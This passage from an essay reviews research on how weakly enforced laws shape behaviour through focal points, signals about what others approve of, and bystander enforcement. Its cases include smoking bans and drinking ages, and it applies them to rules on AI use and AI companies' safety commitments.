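The first row shows the share that would have matched by chance. A spinner has no authority, and half the time it pointed a player towards the losing role, yet it raised compliance by 14 points, compared with 25 for the quiz winner. So more than half of the strongest effect came from simply pointing to an outcome. The difference between the quiz winner and the spinner was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of leader was not. The exact figures should be read with some caution, because each version ran in only two sessions and players in the same room can pick up habits from one another.

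The players also came to think following the message was fair. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fairness of opponents' choices 5.3 when the choices matched the message and 4.5 when they did not. Perhaps an arbitrary rule can start to feel like an obligation once people rely on it.

Unlike these messages, the 2008 experiments mentioned a law, but participants only imagined the disputes. In one experiment, 361 people read that they had adopted a kitten, someone had stolen it, and a stranger called Morgan had bought it without knowing it was stolen. Each side had to either insist on keeping the cat or give in. Some participants also read that the cat was Morgan's under an old court ruling, but that neither side could afford to sue and the police would not get involved.

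To separate the focal point from ordinary respect for the law, the experimenters used two versions of the story. In the Hawk/Dove version, if both sides insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter that might destroy it. The ruling reduced the share who insisted from 44 to 27 per cent. In the other version, a prisoner's dilemma, the cat would go to a responsible new owner, so insisting was always the better choice. The ruling made almost no difference there, with 66 per cent insisting without it and 64 per cent with it. Respect for the law should have reduced insisting in both versions, and a focal point only in the first. The ruling's effect was about 15 points larger in the first version, which could be attributed to the focal point, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). In both versions, the ruling made almost no difference among the 97 people who said they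 had chosen what they deserved.

In the second dispute, ninety-two law students imagined negotiating a contract in which only the compensation for a breach was unsettled. Some read that the law set a default that favoured the other side, but that the parties could replace it. When both sides preferred either side's terms to no contract, the default reduced the share of students who held out for their own preference from 72 to 42 per cent. When each side preferred no contract to the other's terms, the share fell only from 90 to 78 per cent. This time, the difference between the two situations was significant.

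It remains unclear how much more a legal source adds than a spinner does, because McAdams and Nadler compared a law only with no law. The court ruling's effect of 17 points is close to the spinner's 14, but the ruling's figure comes from a hypothetical case about a cat and the spinner's from an experiment with real money.

McAdams and Nadler describe two experiments by other researchers that are closer to the two-company game. Bohnet and Cooter had groups play a game in which everyone did best if all made the same, riskier choice. They then attached a 10 per cent chance of a 200-cent "punishment" to the safer choice, and raised that choice's payoff by 20 cents to keep its average payoff the same. Significantly more people then made the riskier choice. But some may simply have disliked the chance of being punished, or taken the word "punishment" as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

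Tyran and Feld used a game in which keeping one's money always paid more than contributing to a shared fund. When groups of three voted for a penalty too small to change this, contributions were three times as high as with no penalty, or with the same penalty imposed from outside. McAdams and Nadler suspect that some players were happy to contribute as long as others did, so that for them the game was a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and the vote showed them whom they could count on. By that logic, AI companies might learn more about one another from a rule they had agreed to than from one a government imposed. But companies answer to investors, and may be less willing than the students who played the game to give up money for fairness.

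### Unequal sides, private rule-makers and models that fit everything

Wax (2000), in *Expressive Law and Oppressive Norms*, accepts most of the theory but doubts that it can explain how the worst norms change. A driver who gives way at one junction may go first at the next, but in other disputes people are stuck in their roles, for instance because of their sex or race, and a fight hurts one side more. In one of her examples, one side loses 10 in open conflict and the other loses only 2. The weaker side learns to give way, and everyone comes to expect it. The weaker side would have to start the fight to change this, and a law without sanctions does not reduce what it would lose.

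But such norms do change. McAdams attributes this to "cranks" who don't much mind conflict, and Wax to morally outraged people on the losing side, whom a law may encourage to accept the harm that conflict does them. In her account the law's message still matters, but self-interest no longer explains the change. AI companies could face a mild form of the problem she describes if they all wanted a common safety test but each preferred its own. A small company might accept a larger rival's test once. If it had to do so every time, at greater expense, it would have more and more reason to stop using the common test.

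A small conflict may keep two sides from agreeing even when both want to. McAdams and Nadler argue that two players who earn $100 or $99 depending on how they match should have no trouble matching. But Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, cited in *The Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, reported the same year that even minute differences in payoff may cause large coordination failures. The spinner worked despite a $2 gap between winning and losing, so conflict doesn't always defeat a focal point, but a rule may still fail when both sides want a deal.

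Shared expectations may not require a government. Robert Ellickson has described people who keep order among themselves without using the law, and sometimes without knowing what it says. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued, with Barry Weingast, that the body which decides what counts as a breach need not be a state. McAdams agrees that private speakers can create focal points, but he defends law on the grounds that it usually gets more publicity, that its legitimacy can make it stand out among competing messages, and that officials may build a reputation for correctly predicting what people will do. These are differences of degree, and a weak AI rule may have few of these advantages. A school or trade association that people already listen to might do as well, and the Australian pupil's pledge to stay off social media was an attempt to create shared expectations in this way.

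Whoever creates the focal point can choose badly. Gulati warns that a government might endorse an inferior technology, which people would then adopt because everyone else was adopting it. Similarly, a three-month safety test that missed the most dangerous failures could become as stable a norm as a good test.

Eric Posner raises the objection that matters most for AI rules in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*. He recalls that game-theoretic models of norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". They are good at showing that cooperation is consistent with rational behaviour, but less good at showing that rational behaviour must lead to it. In the two-company game, anyone can explain compliance by setting the lone shipper's payoff at 3, or defiance by setting it at 5. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers fixed the payoffs first and then predicted where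 the law would have more effect. Posner praises McAdams for taking the theory's limits seriously.

Outside the laboratory, McAdams and Nadler suggest asking people in real disputes whether they would rather give in than fight, and whether they expect the other side to follow the law. The equivalent for AI companies would be to ask each one, before a rule is announced, whether it would delay a launch if it knew that its rivals would do the same. A company that says no has a conflict of interest, and a rule without penalties is unlikely to change its plans. The answers may be unreliable, however, because a company that would not delay has good reason to say that it would.

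## How a rule tells people what others approve of

An employer's ban on chatbots may change what an employee thinks her colleagues would say if they found out she drafts reports with one at home, even though the ban can't act as a focal point for her. Suppose she has assumed that they see nothing wrong with using a chatbot. If the ban persuades her that most of them consider it dishonest, she has a reason to stop, even if her own opinion stays the same and her employer never checks.

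McAdams described this route in *An Attitudinal Theory of Expressive Law* (2000). People want others to think well of them but often don't know what others approve of. Elected legislators have to know, because they lose their seats if they misjudge voters too often, so the laws they pass are evidence of what voters approve of. A man who learns from a new smoking ban that people mind smoke more than he thought will expect more dirty looks, and may smoke less around others.

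The theory requires people to have misjudged what others approve of, and they often do. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025) cites research in which students overestimated how far their peers approved of drinking, and Saudi men underestimated how many men they knew approved of wives working outside the home. Psychologists call such a shared mistake *pluralistic ignorance*. When researchers told the Saudi men the true figure, more of them allowed their own wives to work. Information can also weaken a good norm. In another experiment, people who learned that Donald Trump had more support in their area than they had thought became more likely to donate to an anti-immigrant organisation. So a rule helps in this way only if people had underestimated how much others disapprove. A rule against theft adds no such information, because people already know that others disapprove of it. Many people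 probably don't know what their colleagues or neighbours think of chatbots, because chatbots are still new.

### What people can learn from a vote

Dharmapala and McAdams (2003) gave a second reason to learn from legislation in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law*. The theorem is an eighteenth-century result about majorities. Suppose 101 legislators vote on whether a product is dangerous, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. A citizen who knows no more than any one legislator should therefore take the result seriously. The same arithmetic applies when legislators judge what the public wants.

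The majority's accuracy depends heavily on legislators judging independently. If all 101 follow one party leader, their vote amounts to a single judgement, and the chance of being right drops back to 55 per cent. Legislators voting on a new technology may well have read the same newspaper stories and met the same lobbyists. Even if they do judge independently, when each has only a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 16 per cent of the time.

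A parent who keeps her son off an app because the vote convinced her that it is harmful is responding to information about risk rather than to norm signalling. Geisinger and Stein (2016) review McAdams's later book in *Expressive Law and the Americans with Disabilities Act*. They note that he considers what a law reveals about attitudes, risks and compliance, and argue that people can infer much else from it. What a law reveals about compliance is already hard to interpret, because a government that introduces a tough new penalty may be reacting to widespread bad behaviour.

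### When a penalty is bad news about other people

Bénabou and Tirole, whose paper first circulated in 2011, put esteem into the same formula as fines. A person complies if

*v* × *e* + *y* + *μ* × (*H* − *S*) ≥ *c*

Here *v* is how much she cares about others and *e* is how much good she thinks complying does, so *v* × *e* is her private motive. The incentive *y* is the expected penalty she avoids, as with seat belts, and *c* is the cost of complying. The remaining term is reputation. Onlookers can't see how much anyone cares, so they guess from behaviour. *H* is the average level of caring among people who comply, *S* is the average among people who don't, and *μ* is how much the difference between *H* and *S* matters to her, which depends partly on how closely others are watching.

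Suppose an employer asks staff to declare any text that a chatbot wrote. For one employee, the private motive is worth 5, declaring costs 10, there is no penalty and *μ* is 2. On a ten-point scale of caring, the staff average is 5. With these invented numbers, her reputational gain depends on how many of her colleagues declare:

| Share who declare | *H* | *S* | Reputational gain |
|---|---|---|---|
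| 10% | 7.7 | 4.7 | 6 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 2.3 | 6 |

If she thinks half the staff declare, her total is 9, so she keeps quiet. If she thinks nine in ten do, her total is 11 because anyone who stays silent looks bad, so she declares. Her total is also 11 if she thinks only one in ten do, because the few who declare look admirable. In that last case, telling her that half the staff declare would make her stop. Bénabou and Tirole show that social pressure is weakest when complying and not complying are both common, as long as people's values cluster around one typical level. A campaign that raises people's estimate of compliance from very low to middling could therefore backfire.

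Suppose she believes that nine in ten declare, and her employer, who knows more about what staff do, introduces an expected penalty of 3. She may conclude that only half declare. Her reputational gain then falls from 6 to 4, so her total rises from 11 to 12 instead of 14. In the model, the penalty still increases compliance overall, but the bad news cancels part of its effect. A rule-maker who knows that nearly everyone behaves well therefore has a reason to choose a mild penalty, to tell people that "everyone does it, except disreputable people".

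A severe penalty can make people more willing to comply if the rule-maker knows more than the public about how much harm an act does. The severity then suggests that the harm is large, which matters to people who care about consequences. But it doesn't show how closely people watch one another. Every rule-maker would like citizens to believe that their neighbours are vigilant, whether or not they are, so a large fine doesn't prove that anyone is watching.

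The argument for mildness applies poorly to rules that nobody can enforce. People can infer widespread good behaviour from a light penalty only if they think the government could have chosen a heavy one. If the government left out a penalty because it could not catch violators, people can infer little from the omission about how others behave.

One experiment that fits the model is by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013), and is described by Bénabou and Tirole. Two partners' earnings depended on the lower of their two efforts. When the experimenters imposed a substantial sanction for shirking, people worked harder and expected their partners to do the same. But when the sanction was chosen by a third party who had watched the previous round, people who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and worked less. This reaction was stronger than the model predicts, because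 the bad news about their partners outweighed the penalty's incentive to work.

In Tyran and Feld's experiment, a mild penalty raised contributions to a shared fund only when the group had voted for it. According to Bénabou and Tirole, players expected others to contribute more when the penalty received more votes, and these expectations largely explained how much each player gave.

### Do laws change what people think others approve of?

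*Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) reports the largest set of experiments on the question, with 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. The experiments used laws with a sharp cutoff, such as a minimum age for buying alcohol. Selling a drink to someone aged 17 years and 11 months does about as much harm as selling it to someone two months older, so if people judge the first sale much more harshly, the law is the likely reason.

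In a working paper, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) had British participants read short stories, one of them about a shopkeeper selling alcohol to a young man known as a local vandal. Each participant saw only one version of each story, in which the behaviour was either legal or illegal. Most participants rated how socially appropriate the behaviour was. They could win £30 for matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed. The four possible ratings ran from −1 to 1, spaced 0.67 apart.

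| Law | Change across the line | Drop in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month to 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol | 18 years 1 month to 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | 100 euros below the limit to 100 above | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Drink-driving | 0.079% blood alcohol to 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding | 69 mph to 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

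The ranges cover students and two samples of the general public. For the first three laws, crossing the legal line lowered the rating by more than a full step on the scale. The effect was weaker for driving, and among students the speeding result was not statistically significant. In a Chinese student sample, speeding was one of the two strongest cases, so the pattern varies by country. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) repeated the method with more than 4,000 Americans and twelve stories. The effects were again generally strong, and in eleven of the twelve stories they did not differ significantly by race or gender.

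These experiments are good evidence that laws change perceived approval, but, as Lane and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show that people learn about public opinion from laws. The design assumes that Parliament had no special knowledge of what happens at exactly 18. Lane and colleagues explain the drop by what breaking the law reveals about the person. A shopkeeper who sells to a 17-year-old risks a penalty and a criminal record for the same profit, so he must care less about others than one who waits until the buyer turns 18. The 2,767 people they asked about the characters' other behaviour thought those who had narrowly broken the law were less likely to keep a promise or return excess change.

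That explanation gives less support to weakly enforced rules, because breaking a rule reveals less about a person when nobody risks a penalty or a record. In this model, the drop should therefore be smaller for such rules. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants who thought a breach was hard to measure or might be accidental generally showed a smaller drop, but the evidence that police tolerance mattered was weaker. The stories also told every participant what the law was and that the character knew it, whereas people rarely know what a chatbot's terms of use say or whether another user knows them.

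Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. In a separate experiment, both perceived support and personal attitudes shifted when people read that a favourable ruling was likely. The survey result is close to pure norm signalling, though Lane and colleagues warn that media debate around a legal change can also shift norms. The result is also odd under McAdams's theory, because the judges don't face election. Perhaps people expected others to follow the Court, or noticed the celebrations more than the judgment.

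Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown is closer to a rule that cannot be fully enforced. *How laws affect the perception of norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2020) used daily surveys from around the time it began. People had greatly underestimated public support for social distancing, and the share who believed most others approved rose substantially once the rules were in place. Galbiati and colleagues attribute most of the shift to information. According to Bénabou and Tirole, people moved around less as this belief changed, and the change in belief mattered more than the weakly enforced rules. But seeing empty streets may itself have changed what people believed, and frightening news from hospitals was also arriving every day.

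The effect of such a rule may not last. Roy (2025) points out in *Can Laws Send the Right Message* that French people relied on the law during the first lockdown to learn what was acceptable, but resisted more by the time of the second set of restrictions months later. By then they had seen for themselves what others did.

### The objection that laws follow opinion

Legislators often ban things that people have already turned against, so a change of opinion may have caused the law. This objection alone doesn't refute McAdams's theory of norm signalling, which depends on laws following opinion, because otherwise nobody could learn about opinion from them. According to the theory, legislators notice the change before citizens do, and the objection succeeds if citizens noticed it just as early. If Australian parents demanded an age limit as loudly as Albanese says, most of them may have known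 what other parents wanted before parliament voted.

The best evidence against the broader claim that laws never change opinion comes from American obscenity cases. American courts assign judges to cases at random, and Democratic appointees have voted more liberally on obscenity than Republican ones. Chen and Yeh (2025), in *How do rights revolutions occur?*, used this to study all American obscenity precedents since 1958, and found that liberal rulings made sexual attitudes and behaviour more liberal, with the media spreading the message. Because the rulings depended on which judges were randomly assigned, local opinion can't have produced them, but they also weren't evidence of local opinion. Either people took them as a sign of public approval anyway, or the rulings had their effect in another way, such as by making sexual material easier to find.

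In *Expressive Theories of Law: A Skeptical Overview* (2000), Matthew Adler argues that what a law means has no moral importance of its own and that only its effects count. A defender of weakly enforced AI rules can accept this, since the claim that these rules set norms is about effects. But if people learn from a law only as they learn from an opinion poll, a government could publish a poll instead. According to Roy, McAdams answers that polls are less frequent and less up to date than laws. That is hard to maintain for AI, which pollsters ask about often.

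Roy's own, more practical objection is that people can't learn from a law they haven't heard of. A 2008 German study found that fewer than half of the population knew of a two-year-old workplace harassment policy. British employees who said they knew the law on harassment filled in the details from what they saw at work, so they were unlikely to think casual harassment was illegal where it was common. They were using the norm to guess the law, the reverse of what McAdams describes. People also care most about the opinions of those around them. India banned dowries in the 1960s, but six decades later the law has had little effect on a practice rooted in families and communities.

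Bénabou and Tirole note that when people can see a conflict between what others do and what others say they approve of, they tend to follow what others do. A student may accept that her university's ban on chatbots reflects what most people think and still copy the classmates she sees using them every day.

### What an employer or an AI company reveals

Members of a national parliament have to win votes, so its laws reflect public opinion to some extent, though party discipline and lobbying make them an imprecise measure of it. According to Roy, McAdams thought local laws probably represent public attitudes better than federal ones. Staff don't elect their managers, so an employer's ban on chatbots shows what managers want or what their lawyers fear. The employee at home cares what her colleagues think, and she would learn much more about that if the staff had voted for the ban. Players in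 Tyran and Feld's experiment likewise learned much more from a rule when it had been put to a vote. An academic journal's rules fall somewhere in between, since its editors are usually researchers and know what their peers consider cheating.

An AI company's usage policy is poor evidence of what the public approves of, since the company writes it with regulators, lawsuits and its own reputation in mind. A voluntary commitment shows, at most, what the company believes the public wants to hear. But the company knows more than a parliament about how people use its product and what the product can do. If it suddenly tightens a rule against fake reviews, users may conclude that fake reviews are common, which would weaken the stigma against them. If it bans help with making pathogens and says that its models have become good at giving such help, users may conclude that the danger is real.

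Instead of making a rule, a company could publish figures on how few users do what the rule would forbid. People should be wary of such figures. Bénabou and Tirole show that even a well-meaning authority gains by announcing good news about behaviour and withholding bad news, so people should treat its silence as a bad sign. A company with a product to sell has more reasons to be selective.

Lane and colleagues also tested whether a limit without legal force can affect judgements. They added rival limits to their stories, such as a petition saying that driving at up to 75 mph was appropriate and anything faster was not. In seven of ten tests, crossing the rival limit made no significant difference, and in one it made behaviour seem more appropriate. The exception was drink-driving, where in one of the two tests a limit proposed by a panel of scientists had about as much effect as the legal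 one. In every story, though, participants also knew of a legal limit. Many uses of AI have no such law, so a private rule might affect judgements more there, particularly if people trust the expertise behind it.

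## How bystanders enforced smoking bans

A ban shows smokers that other people dislike smoke, and it may also encourage those people to tell smokers to stop. Jacobson and Wasserman (1999), in *The Implementation and Enforcement of Tobacco Control Laws*, studied seven American states and 19 localities and found that government agencies rarely enforced the laws against smoking indoors, yet most people obeyed them. However, officials often had to check on shops to enforce the laws against selling tobacco to teenagers.

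Jacobson and Wasserman attribute compliance with smoking bans to changed norms about where people may smoke. This doesn't explain why shops kept selling cigarettes to minors. The most likely reason is that indoor smoke bothers other people in the room, while a sale to a 15-year-old gives both buyer and seller what they want, and nobody else needs to know about it.

### How a ban helps a non-smoker to object

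If a man lights a cigarette in a pub that has no smoking ban, a woman at the next table can ask him to stop, but he can answer that he is doing nothing wrong. A ban gives her a right to clean air, and she doesn't need an inspector to detect a violation because she can smell the smoke. If she complains, the publican has to think about a fine, and the other customers know that she is in the right. The smoker knows all this too, so he may go outside before she says a word. Eventually there is little left to enforce. Robert Kagan and Jerome Skolnick called their 1993 chapter on smoking bans "Compliance Without Enforcement".

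McAdams treats such encounters as a Hawk/Dove game. He shows how a weak penalty can help with the example of a tenant whose landlord keeps letting himself in, and the same numbers can be applied to a pub. Suppose the woman would lose 5 points from an argument and the smoker 1, while either would lose 2 by giving way to someone who insists. The smoker never backs down, because he minds an argument less than putting out his cigarette. A ban then makes the publican likely to take her side, so that each would lose 3 points from an argument. The smoker would now rather give way than argue if he expects her to insist. But she would also rather give way if she expects *him* to insist, so the penalty alone does not settle who wins. For her to win, the ban must also lead both of them to expect that she will insist.

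Non-smokers can gain that expectation in stages. McAdams points out that a no-smoking section gathers non-smokers in one place, so a smoker who lights up there faces more silent disapproval, and people get used to non-smokers having their way there. The authorities can then enlarge the section until it covers a whole airport terminal. By then, smokers have nowhere to go where other smokers would support them.

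Real smoking bans usually carry some penalties. In *Enhancing Compliance with Tobacco Control Policies*, Chaloupka, Cook and colleagues (2008) conclude that social pressure from non-smokers produces much of the compliance, but that clean-air rules need some official enforcement at first. One Californian city planned to combine the two when it banned smoking in bars. According to the Daily Bruin (1997), the city would rely on customers' complaints and fine bar owners, but police would come only if called.

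### Ireland, England and the smokers who went home

The political scientist Henry Farrell would have bet heavily that Ireland's 2004 smoking ban would fail, especially in pubs, but as far as he could tell, the Irish obeyed it almost at once. In *Smoking bans and public norms* (Farrell, 2009), he guesses that the custom of tolerating other people's smoke was much more fragile than it looked, and that the law made it easier for non-smokers to challenge smokers and shame them into stopping. *Folkways and Laws* (2009), a reply to Farrell, explains how a custom could survive with so little support. Drinkers assumed that smokers wanted to smoke and that the non-smokers sitting quietly beside them didn't mind. Most smokers felt at least ambivalent, however, and many had tried to quit. This kind of mistake about what other people want is called pluralistic ignorance. A ban may correct it quickly,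 because everyone in the pub can see who complains and how readily the smokers go outside.

Farrell admitted that he had only anecdotes and personal observation. *Economics compliance and Nick Hogan* (2010), a blog post critical of the ban in England, cites a Department of Health finding of 98 per cent compliance after one year. The post also links to an interview with a publican who was the first man in Britain to go to prison in relation to the ban, so compliance in England was backed by the threat of punishment. Neither source measures how often customers complained. Farrell infers that bystanders mattered because the state could not have done so much by itself. But going outside to smoke is a small sacrifice, and some smokers may have needed very little pressure of any kind.

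The bans seem mainly to have moved smoking to places where no stranger could object. If they had taught people that smoking itself was wrong, smokers should have cut down elsewhere too. But *The Impact of Smoking Bans in Bars on Alcohol Consumption and Smoking* (Burton, 2025) used differences in where and when American bans began, and found no economically meaningful effect on smoking. The economist Jérôme Adda found that adults smoked more in homes and cars after American bans on smoking in public, according to his research institute, RFBerlin (2025).

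People may have internalized a narrower standard, against smoking indoors around others, more deeply. A reader of Farrell's post described a friend who stepped outside to smoke in Michigan, where smoking in bars was still legal, because smoking inside would have felt like urinating on the table. *Banning smoking in parks and on beaches* quotes Kagan and Skolnick's 1993 remark that people did not yet find smoking "disgusting" in the way they did spitting.

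### A bistro that ignored the ban

In *Aspirational Laws in Action*, Depoorter and Tontrup (2023) tested what happens when nobody official enforces a ban and everyone knows it. They worked with a bistro in Lower Saxony, Germany, where the law banned smoking but let the owners set aside a second room for smokers if they put a sign on the door. On some days the bistro put up the sign, which made smoking in the back room legal. On other days it took the sign down, so the ban applied, but the staff left the ashtrays out and never asked anyone to stop. The staff always enforced the ban in the front room.

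The researchers hid a particle counter in the back room and recorded how long non-smokers stayed and what they spent:

| | Back room, smoking legal | Back room, ban ignored | Front room, ban enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles per cubic centimetre | 40,230 | 32,117 | about 4,000 |
| Average stay | 66 minutes | 54 minutes | 69 minutes |
| Average spending per person | €10.15 | €6.79 | €9.67 |

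With the ban in force, the air contained about 20 per cent fewer particles, and 71 per cent of the non-smoking guests or groups encountered someone smoking, compared with 90 per cent when smoking was legal. So the unenforced ban had some effect on smokers. Yet the non-smokers left 12 minutes earlier and spent a third less, even though the air was cleaner. In exit interviews they were no more sensitive to smoke than guests on the other days, and no more in favour of legal protection from it. Depoorter and Tontrup conclude that the guests minded the violation of their right more than the smoke.

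However, guests who objected to the smoking left rather than enforce the ban themselves. The researchers saw nobody cough pointedly, frown or complain. A guest who complained could expect little help from a bistro that had supplied the ashtray, and the smoker could have told her to move to the front room. The departures did eventually lead the management to enforce the ban, but only because someone had measured the guests' behaviour and told the owners what it was costing them.

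The size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the rule ran on only three days, so a few slow afternoons could explain part of the difference, although the pattern held across all three weekends. While the ban applied, even guests who met no smoker stayed only 59 minutes on average, 7 minutes less than guests in the room where smoking was legal. A violated right doesn't easily explain why they left sooner, unless the smell of earlier cigarettes was enough to annoy them.

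### Bars where the customers were the smokers

Most Californian employers complied voluntarily when the state banned smoking in workplaces other than bars in 1995, but many bars ignored the ban when the state extended it to them in 1998. Montini and Bero (2008), in *Implementation of a workplace smoking ban in bars*, interviewed 28 bar owners, 30 local enforcement officials and 12 activists to find out why.

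The law protected bar staff, who breathed the smoke all evening but depended on the owner for their jobs. One owner allowed smoking in the poolroom and assured the women who worked there that a ventilation hood would keep them safe. Owners were unwilling to confront customers who smoked because they needed their business. One owner who obeyed the law had twelve customers on a Friday night, while the bar next door, which allowed smoking, was packed. After a few months, this owner began letting people smoke after ten o'clock. In the game with two AI companies, a company is in the same position if it is willing to test its model for longer as long as its rival does the same.

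People who complained could not count on official help either. The police said enforcement was the health department's job, and the health department said it was the fire department's. In one area this went on for almost two years. One official had to cover 1,400 bars alone. A district attorney told an owner facing a $300 fine that he smoked too and thought the law was bad, and offered to recommend a fine of $50 instead. Only 28 of the 231 owners whom Montini and Bero wrote to took part, so the interviews can't show how common such cases were, but they do show how non-compliance spread from one bar to the next.

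The Netherlands had a similar problem in 2009, judging by readers' comments under Farrell's post. Resistance centred on small bars that regulars had treated as a second living room for decades, and the government seemed ready to exempt bars whose owners worked without staff. Such a bar has no employees to protect and perhaps no customers who want the smoke gone. Smoke was easy to see in both the Dutch and the Californian bars. The Californian bars lacked people who were free to object and officials who would support them. The bars with Dutch regulars lacked support for the rule itself.

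### How a strict rule can silence the people who would enforce it

*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) presents a model that helps explain these failures. People choose how much to engage in a harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and each is then paired at random with someone who can see what they do. Everyone suffers from other people's bad behaviour. Partners also lose more the more their behaviour differs, as when one business wants to declare a sale and the other wants to hide it. The law sets a limit, and people can report a partner who exceeds it only if they are within the limit themselves, because an investigation would expose them too.

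In the simplest version, every law-abiding person reports a law-breaking partner, so the chance that a law-breaker pays the fine is

*p* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *s*

where *g* is the chance that officials notice without help and *s* is the share of people who obey. If *g* is 5 per cent and 90 per cent of people obey, *p* is about 90 per cent. If only 20 per cent obey, it is 24 per cent. This is the same *p* as in the seat-belt formula, except that it now depends on how everyone else behaves. Unless the fine is very large, widespread obedience and widespread law-breaking can therefore both be stable under the same law.

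A sudden, strict law can lead people to break it and bystanders not to report them. In an invented example, everyone's behaviour rates 6 on a scale of harm. People care almost only about matching their partners, and they lose the square of any difference. The government sets a limit of 2 for newcomers but not for their older colleagues. A newcomer who obeys loses 16. A colleague who reports a newcomer for staying at 6 would also lose 16, because the newcomer would have to drop to 2, so the colleague stays silent. If the expected penalty from officials alone is 2, the newcomer breaks the law.

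With a limit of 5, the newcomer would have lost only 1 by obeying, less than the penalty. The next newcomers, whose older colleagues are now at 5, can move to 4 with the same loss, and after four such steps people obey the limit of 2. Acemoglu and Jackson prove a general version of this result for people who care mostly about matching others. The conclusion can reverse when a partner's behaviour does enough direct harm. People then obey a stricter law partly to keep the right to report.

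In *Social norms and enforcement laws*, a summary of their research, Acemoglu and Jackson use smoking as an example because bans spread gradually from restaurants and cinemas to other places. The cases above fit this pattern less neatly, since California moved in stages and still failed at the last one, while Ireland's ban worked in pubs almost immediately. The model can accommodate both because enforcement in it depends on how many people in the room already comply. Most people in an Irish pub probably didn't smoke, so potential complainants were there on the first night. In a smokers' bar, law-breakers mostly meet one another, so the model predicts weak private enforcement. But Posner complained about this kind of after-the-fact explanation, and testing it would require counting the smokers before a ban and predicting where the ban will fail.

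Acemoglu and Jackson's model also makes reporting look easier than it is. It leaves out retaliation, and the guests in Lower Saxony kept quiet although they were breaking no rule. Akerlof (2015), in *Anger and Enforcement*, suggests another reason for silence. Onlookers punish a breach when it angers them, but they excuse it if a reasonable person in the same position would have done the same. By this reasoning, even nonsmokers would excuse a bar owner whose rivals all allow smoking.

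### Which AI rules have bystanders

The smoking cases suggest four conditions for third-party enforcement, which AI rules meet to very different degrees:

| Condition | Smoking in a pub | Private AI use | AI use at work | An AI company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others notice the breach | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes | Staff may, outsiders seldom |
| Someone it harms is present | Yes | Usually not | Sometimes | Seldom |
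| Many people already want the rule | Usually | Depends on the use | Depends on the workplace | Depends on the promise |
| Someone with power backs complaints | Publican or officials | Rarely | Managers, if they mean it | Uncertain without a law |

Private use of a chatbot is more like file-sharing than smoking in pubs, two cases that Farrell contrasts. Sharing music doesn't affect people nearby the way smoke does. People who see nothing wrong with file-sharing, and who don't expect anyone to punish them, keep doing it.

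At work, a colleague may see the chatbot on the screen, and she has a reason to complain if she has to correct its mistakes. But a blanket ban could stop her from complaining. Acemoglu and Jackson show that an overly strict law on one kind of behaviour can make laws on another ineffective, because people who break the first are afraid to report breaches of the second. If a hospital forbids all chatbots and most of its staff use one anyway, a nurse who does so risks exposing herself by reporting a colleague who pastes in patients' records. She could report him safely if the hospital allowed harmless uses.

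An engineer at an AI company may know that managers skipped a promised safety test, even though the people put at risk are elsewhere. Insiders can help expose wrongdoing when its victims are absent, as they do with fraud. Acemoglu and Jackson cite figures from 2014 in which tips accounted for 42.2 per cent of initial fraud detections and law enforcement agencies for 2.2 per cent. But fraud is a crime, so people can report it to the police or take it to court. An engineer who reports a broken voluntary commitment may have only her managers or a journalist to tell, and outsiders who score companies on their safety practices can judge only what they can find out.

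## How drinking ages work through sellers and parents

A drinking age has few natural enforcers, because 17-year-olds at a party are unlikely to report the drinking. In the United States, where the limit is 21, the police rarely step in either. Wolfson, Wagenaar and Hornseth reported in *Law Officers' Views on Enforcement of the Minimum Drinking Age* (1995) that an estimated 2 in every 1,000 occasions of illegal underage drinking led to an arrest. Suppliers ran even less risk. For every 1,000 people aged 16 to 20 whom police arrested for possessing alcohol, the authorities acted against 130 shops and bars and arrested 88 adults for supplying it. These figures imply that the authorities acted against one shop or bar for roughly every 3,800 illegal drinking occasions and arrested one adult supplier for every 5,700.

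Wolfson and colleagues interviewed 37 police officers in four states, who gave practical reasons for this. Some agencies had two officers on duty for hundreds of square miles, and breaking up one party could take them several hours. Parents told them to "go out and catch real criminals", and some parents supplied the alcohol themselves and ordered the police off their property. Teenagers seldom needed false identity cards, because a friend or sibling over 21 would buy for them. If the chance of arrest is 2 in 1,000 each time, someone who drinks every weekend has about a 10 per cent chance of arrest in a year, so fear of the police may have kept a few teenagers sober but is unlikely to have done much more.

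That leaves three main ways the limit can keep a 17-year-old from drinking. Sellers can refuse to serve her, her parents can refuse to let her drink, and she can decline a drink she could easily have had. A shopkeeper may ask for identification only because he could lose his licence, and her parents may lock the drinks cabinet because the law has convinced them that other parents disapprove of teenage drinking. So what she experiences as an access barrier can result from deterrence or norm signalling. She may decline a drink because she is afraid of her parents, expects her friends to think less of her for drinking, or has internalised the limit.

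### What the limits achieved anyway

After Prohibition ended in 1933, almost every American state set the drinking age at 21. Many lowered it to 18, 19 or 20 in the 1970s, then raised it again by 1988 because the federal government had threatened to withhold highway funds. Researchers could therefore see what happened when the age moved in either direction. Wagenaar and Toomey (2002), in *Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws*, reviewed the studies published from 1960 to 1999. The better-designed analyses gave these statistically significant results:

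| Outcome | Analyses | Less of it with a higher age | More of it with a higher age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking | 33 | 11 | 1 |
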